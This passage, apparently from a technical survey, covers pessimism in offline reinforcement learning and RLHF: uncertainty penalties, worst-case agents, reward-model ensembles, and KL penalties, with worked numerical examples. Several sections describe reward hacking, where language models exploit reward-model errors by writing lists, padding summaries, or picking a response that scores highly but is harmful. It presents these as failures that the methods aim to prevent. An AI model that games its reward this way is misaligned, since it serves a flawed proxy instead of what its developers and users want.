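| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest disagreement between two models | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the models' log-likelihoods | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence of one model from the rest | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation combines the noise the models predict with the disagreement between their average predictions. It did best, though only slightly better than MOPO's statistic. For the two-legged robot, its correlation was 0.82 on records from other policies but 0.61 on steps where policies had exploited the model, so the estimates are less reliable in the situations the penalty is meant for.

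They also track model error better than they track novelty. Lu and colleagues labelled the worst tenth of steps and measured how often a labelled step had a higher ensemble standard deviation than an unlabelled one. It did 90% of the time when the labelled steps were those with the largest model error, and 79% of the time when they were those farthest from the recorded data. A policy with this penalty can therefore go far from the recorded data if the models' predictions agree there. This is useful when the predictions are right, but the penalty does not reliably keep the policy close to that data.

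The best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39 across all statistics, and from about 1 to 37 across datasets where the search chose the ensemble standard deviation. On the hopper dataset where MOPO had done badly, a λ of 39 with longer imagined episodes and more models raised the score from 25 to 106, so much of the original failure was due to the settings. MOPO's statistic is a maximum, so it tends to rise as models are added, and the same λ then imposes a heavier penalty.

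*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) also reports that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often lead to worse performance and weaker generalisation. A fixed penalty can restrict exploration if the agent later resumes learning in the real environment. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids choosing one λ by producing a set of policies with different levels of pessimism.

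### The worst plausible world

Another approach is to prepare for the worst model that the evidence leaves plausible. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that assigns a probability to each of many world models and updates these probabilities with evidence. The agent selects models from the most probable down until their probabilities add up to a set threshold, say 95%, and follows the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. The designer can make the agent more cautious by raising the threshold.

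Suppose a familiar action returns 9 for certain, and three equally probable models predict returns of 4, 10 and 16 for a new one. The new action's predicted return averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4.9, so an agent that penalises the standard deviation with weight λ tries it when λ is below about 0.2. A worst-case agent whose set includes all three models values the new action at 4 and chooses the familiar one, and it would do the same even if the third model predicted 1,000.

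In return, the agent gets protection against dangers that nobody has listed. For any event that has never happened, one of its models behaves exactly like the true world until the event and then gives zero reward forever. Evidence can't count against this model before the event, because it makes the same predictions as the true one. If the share is large enough to include this model, the worst-case value of causing the event is zero. The agent then does something else or defers to a mentor, a human or trusted policy that can act in its place.

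Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least 1 − (1 − share)/w, the agent will never be the first to cause the event, where w is the twin's initial probability. If w is 0.005, a share of 99.99% gives a guarantee of 98%, while a share of 95% gives no guarantee. The proof requires the true world to be among the agent's models and the event to be simple enough for those models to detect. The guarantee covers good new events as well as disasters, so the agent relies on the mentor to cause either kind first.

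In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. Cohen and Hutter cannot bound how long this takes, because a general environment may contain traps from which no agent can recover. The agent can be computed only with very simple models, so it is a theoretical ideal, whereas MOPO is a working algorithm. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

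### Trying the unknown action and adapting

A penalty on uncertainty and a worst-case rule both discourage actions whose outcomes are uncertain. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) objects that an agent that can learn after deployment may do better by trying unfamiliar actions. Its example is a bandit with two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the records contain only pulls of that arm. The agent then gets 100 pulls. The agent's models disagree about ten times as much about the unseen arm as about the known one, so a large enough λ makes it choose the known arm every time, even if the other would always pay.

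A Bayesian agent averages over its beliefs instead, and changes its behaviour as it sees results. Suppose it thinks the unseen arm is equally likely to pay with probability 0.2 or 0.8. It could try that arm ten times, then keep whichever arm looks better. If the unseen arm is good, the agent earns about 80. If the arm is bad, the agent earns about 2 from the trial and 45 from the remaining pulls. Ignoring the small chance that it picks the wrong arm after the trial, its average is 63.5, against 50 for the cautious agent. The gain depends on being able to adapt, since an agent that had to commit to one arm in advance would expect 50 from either.

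To apply this to robots, Ni and colleagues train 100 models, draw one at random for each imagined episode, and give the policy a memory so that it can learn to adapt to whichever model it is in. Without a penalty, their main problem is overestimated values, which they reduce by using long imagined episodes. The agent has to guess the value of whatever happens after an episode is cut off, and discounting shrinks the effect of that guess more when the episode is longer. At γ = 0.99, the guess counts for 95% of its value after 5 steps but 8% after 256. Although they drop the penalty, Ni and colleagues still end an imagined episode when uncertainty exceeds the highest level found in the records.

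The method had the best average score to date on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those improvements were statistically significant. It averaged 80.1 on the standard running tasks, against 83.6 for the best penalised method, and 28.8 in maze navigation, against 64.9 for the best competing model-based method. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and 5 of the 7 with better behaviour and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage.

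Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to their own method, with λ scaled by the average uncertainty in each dataset:

| Average score | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robots, D4RL benchmark | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Running robots, NeoRL benchmark | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Maze navigation | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

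Heavy penalties clearly hurt on average, although the comparison somewhat favours λ = 0 because the other settings were tuned without a penalty. Some tasks still gained a lot from a penalty. On one hopper dataset with narrow coverage, the right penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. These results are good evidence against using a heavy penalty everywhere, but not against using one when the data has narrow coverage.

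A method without an uncertainty penalty can still use other penalties. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also average over models and call their approach "pessimism-free", but they include a weighted penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A simulated robot that falls over can start a new episode, but an injured patient or car passenger may not recover. Suppose the first pull of the unseen arm has a 10% chance of breaking the machine, after which neither arm gives any reward. Pulling it still has an expected return of about 57, compared with 50 for never pulling it, so the Bayesian agent, which maximises expected return, pulls it. Many operators would not accept a 10% chance of permanent loss for a 14% higher average return. Ni and colleagues therefore suggest restoring uncertainty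 penalties in safety-critical uses.

The agent can only weigh this danger if its models include it. An ensemble trained on records without breakdowns is unlikely to predict one, and if all its models predict with high confidence that the machine is safe, an uncertainty penalty won't stop the agent. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem because its models include a disaster for every unprecedented event they can detect, but that is also part of why nobody can run it on a realistic task.

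## Penalising an uncertain reward model

A learned reward model can overrate an answer, just as a learned model of an environment can overrate an action. In RLHF the risk grows during training, because the language model starts to write answers unlike the ones people compared to train the reward model. Many designers therefore train several reward models on the same preferences and lower the reward for answers whose scores vary between models.

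### Combining several scores

Suppose five reward models score answer X 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3, and all five score answer Y 6.5. In 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to turn such scores into one reward. They used the mean, the minimum, and

mean − λ × variance

where the variance now measures disagreement between the members instead of variation between episodes. X has a mean of 7. Its squared deviations add up to 20, and dividing by one less than the number of scores gives a variance of 5. Y has a variance of zero.

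| Rule | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6.5 | X |
| Minimum | 3 | 6.5 | Y |
| Variance rule, λ = 0.05 | 6.75 | 6.5 | X |
| Variance rule, λ = 0.2 | 6 | 6.5 | Y |

The variance rule selects Y when λ is above 0.1, because the penalty of 5λ then exceeds X's half-point lead. Coste and colleagues instead divide by the full number of scores, which gives a variance of 4 and raises the threshold to 0.125.

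The mean offers little protection if one member is badly wrong. If four members score an answer 5 and the fifth scores it 20, the mean is 8, which beats Y. The minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer, but a single mistaken low score can cause a good answer to be rejected. The variance rule falls between the two when λ is moderate.

The minimum and the variance only make sense if the members share a zero point. Adding a constant to all of a member's scores doesn't change its predictions, so one member could score two answers 6 and 5 while another scores them 106 and 105. The minimum would then always come from the first member, and the variance would be very large. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve this by training the reward models with a small added penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards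 zero.

### Early results

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained five much smaller reward models, differing only in their random seeds, on its choices between pairs of answers. In some runs they flipped a quarter of these choices, since human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They then optimised a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against the small models and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

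One optimisation method was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the true reward over a single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the true reward eventually fell when the ensemble's scores were averaged, but not when the minimum or the variance rule was used.

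In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance rule reduced this decline but did not prevent it. Adding a small penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, with β = 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which reduced performance a lot. With noisy labels, the variance across the ensemble rose about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule with λ = 0.1. This suggests that the language model had been exploiting individual members' errors and that the variance penalty discouraged it.

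Most of the λ values tested worked well, and four ensemble members did about as well as five. But the simulated judge makes this an easier test than real RLHF. The small models had to match another reward model, so the experiment could not show what happens when human preferences themselves contain a misleading pattern.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. They treat an answer's reward r as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p can put equal probability on each member's score. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution q in order to lower the average reward, but pays β times the KL divergence of q from p. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

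the minimum over q of E_q[r] + β × KL(q, p)

where E_q is the average under q. To solve this, let Z be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let q* be p with each reward's probability multiplied by e^(−r/β)/Z. Then ln q* = ln p − r/β − ln Z, and substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives, for every q,

E_q[r] + β × KL(q, p) = −β ln Z + β × KL(q, q*)

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions match. The adversary's best choice is therefore q*, and the score is

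−β × ln E[e^(−r/β)]

This is entropic risk with an aversion of 1/β, applied to the possible scores of a single answer instead of the returns of different episodes.

For answer X at β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of the score of 3 from 20% to about 97%. The average reward falls to 3.13, and the penalty for changing p adds 1.45, for a total of 4.58. When β is very large, the penalty keeps p almost unchanged, so the total is close to the mean of 7. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the total approaches the minimum of 3.

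The variance rule follows if p is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The average of e^(−r/β) is then exactly e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). Five discrete scores are not normally distributed, so for X the two formulas differ:

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact score of X | Gaussian score of X |
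|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 6.52 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.58 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3.40 | −3 |

The Gaussian score of −3 is below every member's score, so no reweighting of those five scores could produce it. For X this happens whenever β is below 0.625. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score and the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few members. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five members.

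The formula removes the need to choose λ only if two separate weights are set equal. One penalises the adversary for changing the reward distribution. The other, the KL weight that designers of RLHF already choose, penalises the language model for departing from the reference policy. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity and acknowledge that they could differ. At the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, setting them equal gives λ = 50, which is 500 times the 0.1 they used in reinforcement learning. X would then score −243. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, so it gives no evidence that the tied weight works better than a tuned one.

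Uncertainty alone does not require pessimism either. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation that leads to β × ln E[e^(r/β)], which raises the score of an uncertain answer. At β = 1, X would score 7.78. They choose the pessimistic version to protect against reward hacking.

### Estimating uncertainty without a full ensemble

Five large reward models take up a lot of memory, and each has to score every answer during training. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduces these demands by sharing one frozen language model among all members. Each member adds only a small set of its own weights, often less than 1% of the model's size. These members tend to be too similar, so the training also encourages their weights to differ. The penalty uses the standard deviation of their scores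 and has a weight separate from the KL weight.

Another method needs only one reward model. The last step of a typical reward model multiplies a list of features of the prompt and answer by learned weights and adds up the results. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate how well the preference data determine those weights for a new answer. Their estimate is

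b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where e is the new answer's list of features, M is the sum of eeᵀ over the answers in the preference data plus a small constant on its diagonal, and b depends on the desired confidence. Suppose 100 training answers have only feature 1, and 4 have only feature 2, always with a value of 1. Ignoring the constant, the uncertainty is b/10 for a new answer with feature 1 and b/2 for one with feature 2. This is the 1/√N penalty of offline reinforcement learning, extended from counts of actions to features of answers. The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network.

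Zhang and colleagues also argue that penalising each answer separately is too pessimistic. If one answer has a feature value of 1 and another −1, a weight that is too high overrates the first but underrates the second. Separate penalties assume that both are overrated, which cannot be true under any single set of weights. Their algorithm instead looks for the one plausible set of weights that is worst for the language model's answers on average.

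In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one model to predict several quantiles of the human rating. They use held-out ratings to choose an interval around the prediction that should contain the rating about 90% of the time. A wide interval weakens the answer's influence on training. If the answers to a prompt have an estimated true variance of 4, an answer with a noise variance of 1 keeps 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of its influence, and one with a noise variance of 12 keeps 25%. The method also weakens the training signal against an uncertain answer with a low score, so it isn't pessimism in the usual sense.

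Pan and colleagues tested how well each method predicted ratings on the half of the test answers it was most confident about. On three datasets, their method had an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.543, 0.794 and 0.985, compared with 0.395, 0.632 and 0.881 for an ordinary ensemble. These are offline results, and the researchers leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work. The quantiles may mostly reflect noise in the ratings (aleatoric uncertainty), so an unfamiliar answer could still get a narrow interval.

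A broader comparison, *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026), tested the accuracy and calibration of four common methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including two kinds of ensemble. A reward model is calibrated if, when it gives an answer an 80% chance of being preferred, people prefer that answer about 80% of the time. The best method depended on the dataset and the size of the model, but the choice of starting model had a larger effect. Methods that keep the starting model's features fixed did much better if that model had already learned to score answers. The study did not test whether better uncertainty estimates prevent reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

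### When every member makes the same mistake

An ensemble can reveal an error only if some of its members do not share it. Eisenstein and colleagues studied this in 2023, using human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each, giving 25 for each task and model size. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two with different pretraining seeds picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time.

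Averaging reward models from different pretraining runs helped. When a single reward model of the largest size chose among summaries of Reddit posts, its choice beat a summary from the starting model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five runs. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the errors. In general, the mean did about as well as the more cautious rules, and the minimum did worse.

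Reinforcement learning still found errors that the ensemble did not correct:

- For a helpful assistant, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more from the original.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured these changes with the mean of the five scores. Since only three of the five members led to that many lists when used alone, the minimum or the variance rule might have reduced that problem. Neither rule can do much about an error that all the members share equally. If every member overrates an answer by 4 points, the variance is unchanged and the minimum is also 4 points too high.

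Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble's disagreement can reveal about its error. In their simplest case, each of J members' scores is the true quality plus a shared error with variance C and an independent error with variance U. Averaging reduces only the independent part, so the variance of the mean's error is C + U/J. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' scores with divisor J, is U × (J − 1)/J, which does not depend on C.

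| Five members | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|
| C = 4, U = 1 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| C = 0, U = 5 | 4 | 1 |

A designer who trusts agreement among members would prefer the first ensemble, although the variance of its error is more than four times as large. If five members all score an answer 6.5, the answer may be worth 6.5, or it may be worth 2, with every member overrating it by 4.5. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the members' scores alone can distinguish such cases.

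Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove the bias they share either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that is best for the biased average.

Afrin and Shihab also compared aggregation rules on school maths problems, where they could check the answers. For each of 120 test problems, they used scores from five reward models to choose among 32 answers. They chose a correct answer for 12 problems using the mean score, and for 13 using either the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty. Only about 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so this test could have missed a modest advantage for the cautious rules.

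### Making shared errors visible

Designers can make the ensemble members more diverse by pretraining each one separately, as Eisenstein and colleagues did. This is expensive, and it cannot correct a pattern in the preference data that all the members learn from. In the Reddit data, people preferred slightly longer summaries on average. Whatever its random seed, a reward model that learns this accurately may keep rewarding length far beyond the lengths people judged.

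An ensemble's disagreement is more useful when it is better calibrated. If the ensemble reports half the true standard deviation, its variance is a quarter of the right size, and λ has to be four times as large to compensate. A designer who fixes λ at 1/(2β) can't make that correction. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary preference labels record a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same way, and they suggest training on how confident the annotators are instead. But a model calibrated on held-out preferences may not stay calibrated once reinforcement learning changes the answers, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge about their own intervals.

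An outside measure of quality can reveal errors that an ensemble's members share, if its own errors are independent of theirs. Exact answers to maths problems provide such a measure, but open-ended questions have no exact answers. Using another reward model as the standard can overstate the shared error, because the standard's random mistakes look like an error shared by every member being tested. Using this kind of comparison, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Noise in the standard may have made that estimate too low.

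Distance in feature space can be a warning sign even when all the scores agree. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to keep only the features that help predict preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that reward-hacked answers tended to lie far from the starting model's answers in this feature space. They subtract a penalty for this distance during training. To measure it, they use Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations from the average and allows for correlations between features.

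This penalty does not depend on disagreement between reward models, so it can discourage an error that every model shares. It can also discourage a good answer that is unusual, and it may miss hacking that uses familiar features. The lists in the 2023 experiments are a plausible example of hacking it would miss. About 8% of the answers in the preference data already had that format, so a single list might not look unusual, even though it is clearly unusual for a model to write lists half the time.

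## Penalising distance from a reference policy with KL divergence

A penalty on distance from a reference policy can discourage even an error that every reward model shares, because it makes a response costly whenever the reference policy would rarely have given it, whatever its score. In RLHF, the designer maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference policy (usually the starting model) and β is the KL weight. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007, which Ziegler and colleagues adapted to language models in 2019.

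### What KL divergence measures

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of π from π_ref is

KL(π, π_ref) = the sum over all responses y of π(y) × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and training changes these to 0.683, 0.204 and 0.113. The first response contributes 0.683 × ln(0.683/0.9), or −0.19, to the KL divergence. The second contributes 0.15, and the third contributes 0.53 because it has become 113 times as likely. The total is 0.49 nats.

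The order of the two policies matters. KL(π, π_ref), often called reverse KL, averages over the trained policy's responses, while forward KL, KL(π_ref, π), averages over the reference's. Suppose the reference insults the user once in a million responses and the trained policy does so once in ten. Reverse KL is 1.06 nats and forward KL is 0.11. Suppose instead that the reference alternates evenly between two good answers and the trained policy always gives the first. Reverse KL is then 0.69 nats and forward KL is infinite. Reverse KL therefore suits a designer who worries more about new behaviour than about losing some of the old. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert explains that reverse KL punishes responses the reference would not give. It is also convenient, because training already produces samples from the trained policy.

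*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) notes that reverse KL is finite only if the trained policy never gives a response that has zero probability under the reference. Language models normally assign every possible continuation a nonzero probability, so the penalty stays finite, though it can be large.

### Computing it token by token

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate KL divergence from samples. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The log-ratio for the response is therefore the sum of the tokens' log-ratios.

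Suppose the trained model gave the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference gave them 0.25, 0.8 and 0.6. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and 0.41. They add up to 1.10, which is ln 3, because the trained model was three times as likely as the reference to write this response. A single response can have a negative total, but the average over many samples approaches the KL divergence, which is never negative.

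Many implementations replace each log-ratio with x − 1 − ln x, where x is the reference's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. This has the same average, because x averages 1 over the trained model's choices, but it is never negative and usually varies less. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with one version can still produce different results from training with the other. The result also depends on whether the algorithm subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, the quantity that training directly reduces by adjusting the model's weights.

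| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Correct on average, stable | No penalty on average, often unstable |
| x − 1 − ln x | Incorrect, training collapses | Incorrect, but stable |

When the log-ratio is used in the loss, its gradient averages to zero because a model's probabilities must add up to 1, so it contributes only noise. The stable version with x − 1 − ln x, which GRPO uses, actually reduces forward KL at each token. In mathematics training at β = 0.05, subtracting the log-ratio from the reward beat that version by an average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science tests for one model, and by 16% and 4% for another. A published value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which estimator was used and whether it was applied to the reward or the loss.

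### Total and average distance

A model that differs from its reference by 0.01 nats per token is 1 nat away over a 100-token answer, but 100 nats away over 10,000 tokens of reasoning. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.01, a penalty on the total subtracts 0.01 from the short answer's reward and 1 from the long one's, reducing it to zero. A penalty on the average per token subtracts 0.0001 from each. To reproduce the penalty on the total, the designer would have to multiply β by the number of tokens.

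*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that the total KL divergence grows at least in proportion to a response's length when a constant share of tokens deviates by at least some minimum amount. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) points out that the variance of a response's log-ratio also grows with length, which makes the total noisier. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that token-level penalties became popular as models' reasoning grew longer.

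*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, averages both the KL penalty and the reward term over a response's tokens. Each token in a longer response therefore counts for less, but dividing by length doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty within the response.

### The optimal policy

The objective has an exact solution when KL is the total for the whole response. For a given prompt, let r(y) be the reward for response y, let Z be the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, and define

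π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for every policy π,

expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

*Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) uses this identity to prove that π* is the only optimum, since Z does not depend on π. The same argument applies to the imaginary adversary in the formula for uncertain rewards, with the sign of the exponent reversed.

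*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus. At the optimum, the net value r(y) − β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) is equal for all responses. If one response had a higher net value, the policy could improve by giving it more often, until the growing log-ratio cancelled the advantage.

When the KL penalty has weight β, the optimal policy multiplies a response's odds against another by e, or about 2.7, for each extra β units of reward, relative to the reference policy. It approaches the reference policy as β grows and concentrates on the highest-scoring responses as β approaches zero. If correct answers earn 1 and all others earn 0, the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by e^(1/β). For a model that starts out right 20% of the time, the optimal policy is right 65% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.98% of the time at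 β = 0.1. Actual training may stop well short of this optimum.

### Three responses and a flawed reward

Suppose the three responses from the earlier example have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 5, but true rewards of 0, 1 and −5. The second response is better than the first, and the third exploits a flaw in the reward model.

| Policy | Probability of third response | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
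|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 0 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| β = 4 | 0.3% | 0.005 | 0.140 | 0.106 |
| β = 2 | 1.1% | 0.03 | 0.208 | 0.095 |
| β = 1 | 11% | 0.49 | 0.767 | −0.36 |
| β = 0.5 | 93% | 6.2 | 4.69 | −4.6 |

The proxy reward rises with each row down the table, so a designer who saw only that column would choose the worst policy. The third response's probability rises abruptly as β falls. This response becomes more likely than the first once β is below about 0.74, because its 5-point lead then exceeds β × ln(0.9/0.001).

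The penalty works better when the exploit is rarer under the reference policy. If the third response had a reference probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, with the difference added to the second response, the third response's probability at β = 1 would be about 0.01%. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can still fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size.

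Even the best β improves expected true reward only slightly. It peaks at about 0.107, near β = 3.2, whereas a policy that always gave the second response would earn 1. That policy is 2.3 nats from the reference, much farther than the harmful optimum at β = 1. No value of β produces it, because the third response has a higher proxy reward than the second, so lowering β always favours the third.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

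Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for the optimal policy as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r/β) is the weight of the evidence for each response, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reply is inoffensive, and β is 1. The reference policy gives reply X 60% of the time and reply Y 40% of the time. X has a 50% chance of being inoffensive, and Y is certain to be. Multiplying each reply's prior probability by this evidence gives 0.3 for X and 0.4 for Y. The optimal policy therefore gives X 43% of the time and Y 57% of the time, which are also the chances that an inoffensive reply from the reference policy is X or Y. At β = 0.5 the evidence counts twice, so the chances of being inoffensive are squared and X falls to 27%.

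On this view, the penalty is part of what defines the desired behaviour. Without it, the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring response, or a mixture if several tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. They conclude that developers should first decide what distribution of responses they want and then choose a way to approximate it, with reinforcement learning as one option.

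The Bayesian interpretation doesn't determine how much to trust the reward, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers limited guidance on choosing settings. In the three-response example, setting β = 1 means treating the proxy reward as 148-to-1 evidence for the third response over the first. The resulting policy is the correct posterior given that evidence, but the evidence is false.

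### Lost diversity at the optimum

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, show that it often fails to preserve diversity even when training finds the exact optimum. The formula implies that for any two responses,

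π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β)

Suppose two good responses are equally likely under the reference policy, but one scores 0.1 higher, a gap that could easily be noise in the reward model. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the optimal policy is e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely to produce the higher-scoring response as the other.

A different problem arises when two responses have equal rewards. The exponential term in the ratio of their probabilities is then 1, so the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's ratio. If the reference policy is 15 times as likely to give one correct solution as another with the same reward, the optimal policy is too, whatever the value of β.

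*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that every response the reference policy might give keeps a probability above zero. That probability could still be one in 10⁴³, which is so low that no user will ever see the response.

To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up outputting only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model was already more likely to output. The formula predicts that 1 will remain more likely, but not that 2 will disappear, so something in the training process probably strengthened the initial bias. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes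 the collapse to the pressure to maximise expected return, which a KL penalty can oppose but not remove, making careful tuning necessary.

GX-Chen and colleagues fix this by adjusting the rewards of all responses above a chosen score so that the optimal policy gives them equal probability. If the reference policy is 15 times as likely to answer "1" as "2", and the KL weight β is 0.01, the model gets a reward of 1 for answering "1" and 1 + 0.01 × ln 15, or about 1.027, for answering "2". In many runs with this change, the model gave the two answers about equally often.

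The method assumes that high-scoring responses really are good. In the three-response example, a cut-off of 1 would make the second and third responses equally likely. The third response's probability would rise from 11% to 19% at β = 1 and fall from 93% to 31% at β = 0.5, which is still far too high.

### When the reference is nearly certain

The penalty can also become far too strong if the reference policy is overconfident. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference policy was a neural network trained to imitate an expert. In each state, the trained policy draws an action from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference has its own mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The KL divergence is

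ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the two means are 0.1 apart. The divergence is 0.5 nats when σ₀ is also 0.1, about 97 when σ₀ is 0.01, and about 10,000 when σ₀ is 0.001. The training updates also grow roughly a hundredfold for each tenfold drop in σ₀, so learning becomes slow or unstable.

Reference policies trained by imitation tend to have a small standard deviation, σ₀, in unfamiliar states, because training fits the network to the states in the demonstrations and nothing in the data keeps σ₀ large elsewhere. Rudner and colleagues found that σ₀ fell close to zero in unfamiliar states, where the reference had the least information about what to do. The penalty was therefore heaviest in those states and pulled the robot towards poor actions.

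Setting a minimum for σ₀ would stop the explosion, but the reference would still pull the robot towards bad actions. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process as the reference, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Their method significantly outperformed earlier ones on a range of walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

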